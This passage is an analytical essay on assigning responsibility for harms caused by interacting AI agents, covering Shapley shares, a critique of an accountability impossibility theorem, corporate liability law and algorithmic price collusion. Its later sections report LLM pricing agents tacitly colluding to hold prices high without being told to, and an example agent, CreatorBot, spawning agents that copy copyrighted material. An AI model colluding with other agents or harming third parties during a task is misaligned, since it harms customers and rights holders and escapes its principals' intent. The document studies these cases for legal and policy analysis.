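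Jiang and Naumov give an example of the difference between causal responsibility and fault. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time even if its driver braked, so only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on. On their strict standard he alone is responsible for it, and a Shapley calculation would also give him the entire share, though few people would say he was at fault for obeying the light.

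The calculation also depends on what would have happened if a component had not acted, and investigators cannot determine from a log which alternative is the right comparison. For example, D made a difference if it would otherwise have rejected the duplicate entry, but not if it would have been absent and A would have hired another analyst with the same bad rule.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the NESS test and measure each agent's contribution assuming that every agent outside the group under examination does whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. The first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping if it had braked, and the second a 40% chance.

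If both cars had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. By not braking, the first car raises that chance from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if the second does not. The average increase, 0.64, is the first car's responsibility. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. Together they bear 0.88, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.12, because that risk would have existed even if both had braked.

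This method assigns a larger share of responsibility to the car with the better brakes, because they gave it a better chance of preventing the crash. But it would assign none to a car with no brakes. An investigator therefore has to start the analysis early enough to include the decision to drive without brakes. In an agent market, that means including an owner's choice to sell a component that cannot recognise a withdrawn filing.

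Shares also depend on how the components are divided among firms. Suppose the owners of C and D merge in the rearranged case, while both components behave exactly as before. With three parties instead of four, A's share falls from 3/4 to 2/3, or about $6.7 million, and B's doubles to 1/6, or about $1.7 million. The merged firm owes the same 1/6 that C and D owed between them. If twenty separate suppliers made the same error, A would owe 20/21 of the loss and each supplier only about $24,000. A Shapley division would therefore make a supplier owe little for a mistake that many others also make.

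Finally, someone has to decide which parties to include. When Sharma used a method that could test only the agents' decisions, it attributed to them $114,383 of losses that faulty messages had caused. The method's model did not include messages, so it could not attribute any losses to them. An investigator who divides the newsletter loss among four components makes a similar mistake if the error also required the market's table, which had no column for withdrawn filings. Including the market operator as a fifth party in the original case would reduce each firm's share from $2.5 million to $2 million.

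### How much computation the shares require

The Shapley formula requires the loss for every possible group of components. Four components can form 16 groups, counting the empty one, while twenty can form more than a million and fifty more than a quadrillion. Mu and Najib's algorithm goes through every group that excludes the agent in question. Even in Sharma's small simulation, where no run had more than 12 faults, the Shapley method took an average of 280.1 replays per run, compared with 2.3 for finding the smallest sufficient repair.

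For larger groups, researchers estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. Sharma's sampled results differed from the exact ones by 1.88%. Shah tested sampling on an artificial case in which two steps jointly cause a failure and a third is irrelevant. Sampling gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero. The unrounded total was 0.909, compared with the correct 0.91.

Sampling takes more computation when the components are language models, because the same group may behave differently each time, so the investigator has to replay each group repeatedly and average the results. A thousand orders of 100 components could take up to 100,000 replays even before this repetition. Shah also points out that rerunning an early step reruns all the random choices after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore locates the decision that caused a failure by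 looking for the last step at which trying again still has a measurable effect.

A market operator could try to avoid these calculations by checking in advance that its rules always leave exactly one party responsible. Jiang and Naumov studied this kind of check for agents that take turns and act only once. They looked for responsibility voids and for what they call diffusion, where several parties are responsible and each can blame another.

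When the rules are written as a compact logical formula, checking for voids is Π3-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Checking for diffusion is somewhat easier, at Π2-complete, and so, surprisingly, is checking that the rules avoid both problems at once. An operator can still check a small set of rules, but there is probably no method that is fast for every large set.

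### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Shapley shares always add up to the whole loss in the four-firm examples, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga's *The Accountability Horizon* adds a limit based on foresight. Its impossibility proof, which they call the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, uses four axioms:

- **Attributability:** an agent can bear responsibility only if its own action affects the probability of the outcome.
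- **Foreseeability Bound:** an agent's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one agent's share must reach some minimum level.
- **Completeness:** the shares for every type of outcome must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one machine. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. The paper considers outcomes that only the members of such a loop can influence.

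The paper measures a machine's autonomy as the fraction of its actions that its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that an outsider cannot infer. The whole loop gets the score of its least autonomous machine. According to the paper, nobody in the loop can then foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 minus that score.

In a loop of n members with autonomy L, each member's share is at most 1 − L, so the shares total at most n × (1 − L). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if L exceeds 1 − 1/n. Suppose three components and a newsletter editor form a loop because the editor's reaction to each report changes the next one. With four members, the threshold is 0.75. If autonomy is 0.9, each share is at most 0.1 and the four shares total at most 0.4. At least 0.6 of the responsibility, or $6 million of a $10 million loss, stays unassigned.

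The theorem does not cover the original newsletter case, because work passes from B to C to D to A and never returns. According to the paper, such one-way arrangements permit full accountability at any level of autonomy. That is hard to accept, given how little each of the four owners could foresee.

The paper also reports simulations of 3,000 random groups, all of which behaved as the formula predicts. The simulations used that same formula to calculate the unassigned share, so they test the computer code and not whether the theorem fits real systems, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge.

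### Do the axioms fail without any machines?

Suppose a roofer throws a tile into the street, knowing that it has a 10% chance of hitting somebody, and it hits a pedestrian. Nobody else influenced the outcome. The Foreseeability Bound limits the roofer's share of responsibility to 0.1, which leaves 90% assigned to nobody, but Completeness requires the roofer's share to be 1. The axioms therefore conflict even when there is only one person, no machine and no feedback loop. Most people would hold the roofer fully responsible.

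The axiom in *The Accountability Horizon* mistakenly treats the chance of a harm as a limit on responsibility for it. The paper supports the axiom by citing proportional causation, the idea that liability should match the probability that a defendant's action caused the harm. That idea applies when the cause of a past harm is uncertain, as when nobody knows which of several factories made someone ill. In the roofer's case the cause is certain. The 10% is how likely the injury was beforehand, which bears on how reckless the throw was.

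The conflict also arises easily in larger groups. Each agent's probabilities for all the possible types of outcome add up to 1. Four agents can therefore bear at most four units of responsibility in total, but Completeness requires one unit for every type. If an investigator sorts the outcomes into five types, the axioms are inconsistent however little autonomy the machines have. So low autonomy cannot guarantee a valid allocation, contrary to the paper's claim. The paper's proof assumes, based on the NESS test, that the members' probabilities for an outcome add up to at least 1, but the test does not imply this.

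The attributability axiom causes a separate problem. The paper bases this axiom on the NESS test too, but defines it by the effect of one agent's action with everything else held fixed, which is close to the but-for test. If two components each send an error that is sufficient on its own to cause the outcome, neither error makes a difference given the other, so the axiom assigns neither component any responsibility, even though completeness requires that all of it be assigned.

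Harm can be foreseeable even when behaviour is unpredictable. If 95% of the reports from a loop turn out to be false, everyone involved can expect the next one to be false, even if nobody can predict what any component will do. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes this probability of the outcome, but the final limit of 1 − L omits it, so the limit is doubtful for harms that happen often.

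The threshold also rises as the loop grows, from 0.5 for two members to 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. At an autonomy of 0.9, a loop of four leaves 0.6 of the responsibility unassigned, but adding six more members would remove the shortfall, because each can be assigned another 0.1. This is surprising, because the problem of many hands suggests that extra members should make the shortfall worse. Non-Vacuity can rule out very small shares only if its minimum level is high enough, and the proof of the main result does not use it.

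Better monitoring can help even within Tibebu and Shemtaga's model. They say that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy, but their definition counts greater transparency as lower autonomy. If a machine always acts outside its supervisor's approval and 90% of its beliefs are hidden, its autonomy is 0.9. Monitoring that reduced the hidden part to 70% would lower its autonomy to 0.7, below the threshold for a loop of four.

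The theorem shows that limiting each party's blame can be incompatible with assigning all of the responsibility. Anyone who limits each party's share to what that party could foresee must accept that some responsibility will go unassigned, as Mu and Najib do with the 0.12 in the snowy junction. The paper considers a weaker version of Completeness that requires only part of the responsibility to be assigned. In a loop of four with autonomy of 0.9, requiring 40% to be assigned would be just within the limit.

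The law often gives up one of the axioms instead. Strict liability makes a party pay regardless of what it foresaw, and joint liability can make each party answerable for the whole loss, so no exact division is needed. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that their impossibility result no longer holds if the causal requirement applies to the group rather than to each member. The theorem is a reason for lawmakers to choose openly among these options, but it does not show that AI has made accountability impossible.

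## Finding fault in an organisation where no individual is guilty

A firm can owe a quarter of a loss under a Shapley division without having done anything wrong. Most serious crimes and all negligence claims also require fault, meaning a guilty state of mind or a failure to take reasonable care. Finding fault in companies was difficult long before AI, because a company has no mind of its own and each of its employees may have made only a small mistake.

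Courts and legislatures have created four main ways of holding the company liable. All four developed around firms with staff, managers and shared files, so it is unclear how well they work for AI components with different owners.

### Vicarious liability for employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. English courts use the rule mainly in claims for compensation. American federal courts have also applied it to crimes since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates its managers had paid to a sugar company.

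The rule can be harsh on companies that try to obey the law. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. The agent had instructions not to do this, but the appeals court still upheld the company's conviction. The rule is also too lenient in one way, because it applies only when an employee did wrong. If all the employees did their jobs properly and the harm came from their combined actions, the employer is not liable under it.

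An AI component can't take the employee's place. *Operational Agency* points out that a legal agency relationship requires the consent of two persons, and the law treats an AI system as property. Roman law dealt with a similar problem for slaves, who had no legal personality but often ran businesses. A master was fully liable for deals he had ordered. If the slave managed a fund, the master was also liable for other deals connected with it, but only up to the fund's value. A modern legislature could make firms liable for their AI components in much the same way.

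Such a law would cover components that a firm runs, but not necessarily services that it buys, because a customer is generally not liable for an independent contractor's wrongs. In the newsletter case, A's owner bought services from three independent firms, so it would not be liable for their wrongs. If it had owned all four components, it would have been responsible for their conduct. Vicarious liability therefore depends on the boundary between a firm and its suppliers, which the firm can move by outsourcing work.

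Blame may also fall on the person closest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Tesco, the Herald of Free Enterprise and the directing mind

For crimes that require a guilty mind, English law traditionally used the identification doctrine, under which a company had a guilty mind only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" had one. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971).

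A poster in a Tesco shop window offered washing powder for 2s 11d instead of the usual 3s 11d. A pensioner found only full-price packets on the shelf and had to pay the usual price. The evening before, an assistant had noticed that the discounted packets had run out, put ordinary ones in their place and told nobody. The manager had written "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book without checking that shelf.

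The offence required no guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if it had taken all reasonable precautions and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords, then the highest court, had to decide whether the shop manager was another person or, in law, Tesco itself. Lord Reid held that directors and perhaps other superior officers act as the company, while their subordinates only work for it. A board can delegate part of its functions so completely that the delegate acts as the company, but Tesco's board had kept control through a chain of regional directors, area controllers and branch inspectors. The manager was therefore another person, and Tesco won.

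Less than six weeks later, according to Hansard (1971), an MP complained that nobody had expected a large firm to escape by blaming one of its managers. Lord Reid had already answered a similar objection, that the ruling favoured big companies over small shopkeepers. He replied that the manager was the small shopkeeper's counterpart and could himself be prosecuted. His answer is reasonable when one manager made the mistake, but it doesn't help when many people contributed to it.

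The Herald of Free Enterprise disaster was such a case. On 6 March 1987 the ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have checked them had left the car deck. The bridge had no indicator to show the captain whether the doors were open, although captains had asked the company for one. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

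Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but in 1990 he directed the jury to acquit P&O because the evidence did not establish the guilt of anyone senior enough to be its directing mind. English law did not let prosecutors combine several people's lesser faults into one serious fault. Under the same rule, a case based on the four small omissions behind the false financial report would fail, even if one company had owned all four components.

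A 2018 ruling narrowed the doctrine further. According to Taylor Wessing's *Law Commission paper on corporate criminal responsibility* (2023), the court found that, on the facts of the case, even Barclays' chief executive and finance chief were not the bank's directing mind. Small firms are easier to convict because their owners usually do the work or give the orders themselves.

### The senior-manager rule of 2026

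Parliament has since replaced much of this doctrine. Companies have been liable for economic crimes committed by their senior managers since 26 December 2023, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the rule to all offences from 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company also commits it.

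A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how a substantial part of the organisation's activities is run, or in running it. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that this depends on real influence, not job title. The manager need not have been authorised to commit the offence. It is enough that the act was of a type the manager was authorised to do, according to the government's notes on the bill, quoted in Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers*. Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026) warns company lawyers that having taken reasonable precautions is no defence.

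The new rule would probably have changed the result in the Barclays case if the two executives had committed an offence. One Tesco shop among several hundred was hardly a substantial part of the business, so its manager would probably still not count as a senior manager. The reform also leaves the Herald problem largely unsolved, because a single senior manager must still have committed the whole offence.

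Suppose a company uses an AI orchestrator to decide which checks it performs on all its reports. A person with that job might well be a senior manager, but the Act requires "an individual", which excludes software. The company's human managers may no longer make the decisions that went wrong, and may have committed no offence. Handing more of its management to AI could therefore make a firm harder to convict, even though Parliament meant the rule to make convictions easier.

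### What the Bank of New England knew

American courts have sometimes added together what different employees knew, which English courts refused to do. The main authority is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made 31 withdrawals above that limit from one branch. Each time he handed the teller two to four cheques, all for less than $10,000, and received the total in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until prosecutors demanded its records. The jury acquitted McDonough and two head tellers but convicted the bank on all 31 counts.

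The bank was guilty only if it had broken the rule wilfully, which required knowledge and intent. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury could find intent if an employee had wilfully failed to report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

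The bank objected that this would punish it merely for communicating poorly internally. The First Circuit rejected the argument because large companies compartmentalise knowledge and should not be able to plead ignorance for that reason.

The case supports adding up innocent fragments of knowledge less strongly than it first appears to. A teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable, and had once chosen not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker. The bank had also sent managers a memo about reporting multiple transactions. The jury could therefore have found knowledge and indifference without combining what different employees knew.

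Later courts set limits. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit held that securities fraud depends on the state of mind of the official who made or approved the false statement, not on what all the employees knew together. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the government could not combine what different employees knew to prove that a company had knowingly defrauded it.

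If one company owned all four components in the newsletter case, the trial judge's instruction would combine what the staff in charge of B know about the order of filings with what the staff in charge of D know about duplicates, so the company would count as knowing how its system treats a corrected filing. *Southland* would still block a charge of securities fraud unless the person who approved the report knew that it was false. With four separate owners, the instruction would not combine this knowledge, because the doctrine adds up only what one company's employees know and excludes what its suppliers know.

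The instruction covered what employees knew, but B is automated, and nobody may have read the log in which it recorded both filings. If the law treated everything in a company's logs as its knowledge, most large firms would be deemed to know far more than their employees do, but ignoring the logs would reward firms for not reading them. The Bank of New England's second test, flagrant indifference, seems a better guide because it depends on whether the firm had good reason to look.

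### Fault in the organisation itself

A legislature can define corporate fault as bad organisation rather than the guilt of an employee. Australia's federal Criminal Code does this through "corporate culture", which covers a company's attitudes, policies, rules and practices. A court can find a company at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated a breach of the law, or if it failed to create a culture that required compliance. Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022) reports complaints that these provisions were unclear and had produced no successful prosecutions. According to Mondaq's *Reforming corporate criminal liability*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, rejected both this model and American vicarious liability in 2022.

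The UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applies a similar idea to deaths. An organisation is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of its duty of care. Jurors may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. They do not need to find any individual guilty of manslaughter, so the Act removes the main obstacle in the Herald case.

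But the Act requires that senior management's part in organising the activity was a substantial element of the breach, which again makes small companies easier to prosecute. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had a handful of employees. A geologist had died when an unsupported pit collapsed, and the court fined the firm £385,000.

Failure-to-prevent offences depend less on hierarchy. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone performing services for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament later created similar offences for helping others to evade tax and for fraud. The fraud offence has applied to large organisations since September 2025. The person who pays the bribe need not be an employee, so these offences can apply where vicarious liability does not.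 In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had reported its own bribes, because it found the firm's procedures inadequate. Skansen was by then dormant and had no assets, so the court imposed no punishment.

In the newsletter case, a law of this form could require A's owner to have reasonable procedures for catching its suppliers' errors. Existing law does not go that far, because it applies only if somebody has committed the underlying crime. There was no fraud here, since none of the four firms intended to deceive anyone. A legislature would have to tie the duty to the false report instead of to fraud, for example by penalising any seller of financial reports that has no reasonable system for detecting withdrawn filings.

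### Applying the four routes to agent teams and agent markets

Each route depends on a feature of an ordinary company. Vicarious liability requires a defined group of people whose acts count. The directing-mind and senior-manager rules require a chain of command in which somebody near the top did wrong. Collective knowledge requires records or staff that belong to one organisation, and organisational fault requires somebody with a duty to organise the activity.

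| Feature | One firm's team of agents | Market with an operator | Open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Around the firm, though components are not employees in law | Around each firm separately | Around each firm separately |
| Chain of command | Leads up to human managers | Operator sets rules but does not direct the owners' business | None across firms |
| Common records | Available if the firm keeps them | Available if the rules require them | Scattered among owners |
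| Duty to organise | Rests on the firm | Could rest on the operator for its rules | Rests on each owner for its own component |

A company that runs its own team of agents has all four features, so courts can deal with most of its failures by adapting existing law. In an open market, the features exist only within each firm, while the harm comes from what passes between firms. A duty to organise is the easiest of the four for a legislature to create. It could require a market's operator to test common combinations of components, or to provide a column for withdrawn filings. But an open market has nobody who could carry out such a duty for the market as a whole.

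The orchestrator, A, is not an exception, even though it gives instructions to the other components. Its owner is only a customer of the other firms, and controls them by choosing them, writing the orders and checking the results. A court could reasonably find the owner negligent in any of these tasks, but that would be the owner's fault, not the collective's.

### Inferring fault from an AI system's design

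In *Operational Agency*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang propose a way to find human fault behind the acts of a machine that cannot itself be guilty. A court would examine three observable features of the system:

- **Goal-directedness** stands in for intent. Evidence includes the objective that the developer programmed or trained the system to pursue.
- **Predictive processing** stands in for foresight. If the system's own logs warned of a harm, the developer can't easily call it unforeseeable.
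- **Safety architecture** stands in for care. The court considers whether the developer could have added better safeguards at reasonable cost.

The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. Arrows would show who designed, instructed or created what, and each arrow would have a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, based on the three features.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The developer had trained CreatorBot to gather data as fast as possible, with legal compliance a lower priority. CreatorBot's logs recorded a high probability of copyright infringement, and its only safeguard was a simple list of blocked sites. The developer's arrow is therefore heavy. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent,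 but heavy if the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

For the third feature, the proposal borrows a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a check for withdrawn filings costs $20 per report and could prevent a loss of $10 million. The check is worth buying if its chance of preventing the loss is more than one in 500,000. This is a strong argument against A's owner, and it applies equally to the owners of C and D if each could have run the same check. But once one of them runs it reliably, the others would gain almost nothing by repeating it, so the formula is better at identifying a missing precaution than at showing who should have taken it.

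The proposal is most useful for a single firm's system, where lawyers can demand design documents, test results and logs. In the Cruise self-driving car accident of October 2023, for example, the car's sensors had detected a pedestrian, but its software failed to recognise that the person was trapped underneath. The car then performed its standard pull-over manoeuvre, dragging the pedestrian along. An investigator can judge the design of that manoeuvre without deciding what the car intended.

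The foresight test is less convincing. Mukherjee and Chang would also count knowledge contained in a model's training data, but a language model has learned from text about almost every known danger, so the test, taken literally, would make nearly every harm foreseeable. Relying on warnings in logs gives developers a reason to build systems that record fewer warnings. A court could reduce that incentive by treating the lack of a log as careless design.

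Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, there is no fault when emergent behaviour causes a harm that a reasonable developer could not have predicted and that no weak safeguard enabled. They regard this as the correct result, but it means their framework can't close a responsibility gap in which everyone really was careful. The framework can only identify ordinary negligence in some apparent gaps.

The paper also concedes that its framework is harder to apply to platforms where agents pick up strategies from one another. One such platform is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026 and reportedly had 1.5 million agents. The paper suggests adding the platform operator to the graph, along with arrows for the community's influence. It treats an operator's decision to allow unmoderated interaction as a design choice that a court can judge like any other.

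That extension is sensible for a market with an operator, and it would put the market's table under scrutiny in the newsletter case. An open market, though, has no operator to add. A court also can't tell from an arrow drawn from thousands of agents to one how strong the influence was, or which of the agents' owners was careless.

### Whether corporate penalties change conduct

Finding a company at fault is more useful if it changes what companies do, which requires a penalty large enough to matter. In the Bank of New England case, the maximum total fine for the 31 violations was $15.5 million if they were treated as felonies, compared with $31,000 if they were treated as minor offences. The court quoted Congress's wish that firms should not treat serious violations as "a mere cost of doing business".

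The evidence that fines alone deter companies is mixed. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) reviewed studies of corporate crime and found the clearest effect where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections, education and penalties. Results for single measures were less consistent.

The evidence on inspections is some of the best, because California chose some workplaces for safety inspections at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared these with similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell 26% more. Inspectors could impose fines, so the study does not separate the effect of fines from the effect of pointing out hazards.

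Publicity can spread the effect to other firms. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied press releases about large penalties from the American workplace safety agency. Inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the penalised one. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 additional inspections for the same improvement.

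The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, whom *Operational Agency* cites, argues that a company's liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. Otherwise, a company that looks hard for wrongdoing may mainly produce evidence against itself. Good procedures are a defence to failure-to-prevent offences, but not under section 250 of the 2026 Act. Prosecutors can still consider a company's precautions when deciding whether to charge it, and judges can do so when deciding how much to fine it.

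All this evidence comes from human organisations, most of which could fix the problem that inspectors found. A company that runs a team of agents can do the same by changing their instructions or adding a check. In an agent market, C's owner might respond to a penalty by adding warnings to C's tables, but these would have no effect unless D's owner also changed D's program. Publicity might help more, because the owners of other components would learn which combinations are dangerous. They would still need a way to agree on who should fix each one.

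## Finding fault when algorithms raise prices without agreeing to

Vicarious liability, collective knowledge and the duty to organise a business properly all depend on somebody having done something wrong or careless, but firms can harm their customers even when nobody has. Suppose two competitors each tell a pricing program to earn as much profit as it can, which is lawful and ordinary, and the programs end up keeping prices high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to one another, without an agreement. When learning programs do this without being told to, it is called algorithmic collusion. It is probably the best-studied harm that arises from interaction without intent, and lawmakers have already begun to change the rules because of it.

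### How two programs can keep prices high

Suppose two firms, North and South, each sell document parsing in an agent market. A job costs either of them $1 to do, and every week each charges $1.50 or $2. Customers buy 80 jobs a week if both charge $1.50 but only 60 if both charge $2. If just one firm cuts its price, it sells 72 jobs and the other sells 5. The weekly profits are:

| | South charges $2 | South charges $1.50 |
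|---|---|---|
| North charges $2 | $30 each | North $5, South $36 |
| North charges $1.50 | North $36, South $5 | $20 each |

If the firms competed for only one week, each would earn more at $1.50 whatever the other charged. Both would therefore charge $1.50 and earn $20, the competitive outcome.

When the firms compete every week, each can respond to the other's price. Suppose both programs charge $2 until one cuts its price, then both charge $1.50 for two weeks before returning to $2. If North cuts, it earns $36 the first week and $20 in each of the next two, for a total of $76. It would have earned $90 by keeping its price at $2. So neither firm cuts, and the sales records show only two sellers steadily charging $2. Customers get 20 fewer jobs a week than they would at $1.50, and pay 50 cents more for each one.

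Economists call the two weeks of low prices a punishment, and it deters North from cutting its price only if it comes quickly. North gains $6 for each week that South fails to notice the cut and loses $20 in the price war, so cutting would be profitable if South took four weeks to notice. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes makes such a delay unlikely.

A programmer could write this rule by hand, but a program can also find it by trial and error. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate of the future profit from each possible price in each situation, where a situation might be the prices both firms charged last week. After each week, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

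new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this week + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program also sometimes tries random prices. Cutting the price looks attractive at first because it brings in $36. If the rival's program keeps cutting in response, repeated cuts lead to weeks that earn $20, and the program's estimate of what cutting is worth falls.

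### Simulations with simple learning programs

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors. Two Q-learning programs sold similar products, chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The competitive price in this simulated market was about 1.47, and the price that maximised the firms' combined profit was about 1.92. In the main experiment, the programs earned about 85% of the extra profit available from charging 1.92 instead of 1.47.

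High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut too, and both prices then climbed back over several periods. This pattern, the same as in the price war between North and South, is the strongest reason to call the behaviour collusive.

The main objection is that learning took far too long, about 850,000 periods on average. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need almost a century. The share of extra profit also fell with more competitors, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

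Whether simple learning programs sustain high prices also depends on the learning method. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods other than Q-learning, in all 28 possible pairings. Their sellers offered identical goods, so the cheaper one took every sale. After ten million periods, 25 of the pairings had reached roughly competitive prices. But when one method played against a copy of itself, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price.

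### German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the same effect in a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

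Stations with no nearby competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted. When both did, margins rose by 28% according to an early version of the study, and the increase began only about a year later. A margin is a small part of the price of petrol, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station understand its own customers, because stations without competitors should have benefited too. The delay also fits programs that needed time to learn. However, the researchers could not examine the software, so they can't tell whether it learned to respond to price cuts or was programmed to. They may also have misclassified some stations, since they did not observe adoption directly.

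### Experiments with language models

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they need no training in the market where they set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 into Calvano's simulated market for 300 periods, which would be less than two weeks if prices changed hourly. In each period, an agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written earlier. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Nobody told them to cooperate or that their competitor was a computer.

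The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated that goal, while the second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Few business owners would expect such a small difference in wording to matter, and a regulator reading the first set would find nothing improper.

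To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, but nearly all of these were about avoiding them. The researchers then reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with one of those sentences and let the simulation continue. The agent set substantially higher prices than before. Worry about price wars, or at least text expressing it, therefore helped cause the high prices, although such rare sentences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

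The original experiments used a model from 2023, but a 2026 revision found the same result with the much more capable GPT-5.2. It also found high prices when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. This partly answers *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which objects that most experiments pit nearly identical agents against each other in very simple markets, while real firms differ in their models, instructions and information. The same paper notes that there is little field data because companies only recently began using language models for pricing.

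Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm sets up its agent can determine whether prices stay high. Agents that saw the raw history of both firms' prices and chose one price every period kept prices high against each other, even though the cheaper seller took every sale. Agents that received a summary and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. When the researchers paired different setups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other regularly charged slightly less, and both stayed above cost. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions could miss these effects of the setup.

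These experiments make algorithmic collusion a realistic possibility for agent markets, where Huang and colleagues also saw simulated sellers drift into high prices. The best reason to doubt it is the number of sellers that could enter these markets. If anyone can list a new parsing component in a few minutes, North and South may not keep their $2 price for long. Collusion is a greater danger for services that depend on scarce data or a costly licence, where only two or three firms can compete.

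### Why parallel pricing is lawful

Competition law has trouble with this because it mostly punishes agreements. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that the Sherman Act, the main federal statute, and its Californian counterpart prohibit agreements that restrain trade, such as price fixing. The managers of North and South could go to prison for agreeing over lunch to charge $2, but the firms break no law if each charges $2 because it expects the other to match any cut. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". European law also covers looser "concerted practices", but these still require some kind of contact between the firms.

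The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the usual reason for this rule in 1962. A firm with few competitors can't set a sensible price without considering how they will respond, so a court could hardly order it to stop doing so. The court would have to tell the firm what to charge, and judges are poorly placed to set an industry's prices.

Claimants therefore look for evidence beyond the matching prices, such as emails, meetings or conduct that would make no sense without an agreement. This worked fairly well when people set prices, because people usually find it hard to coordinate without talking. Programs that learn to set prices may coordinate without communicating, so there may be no such evidence.

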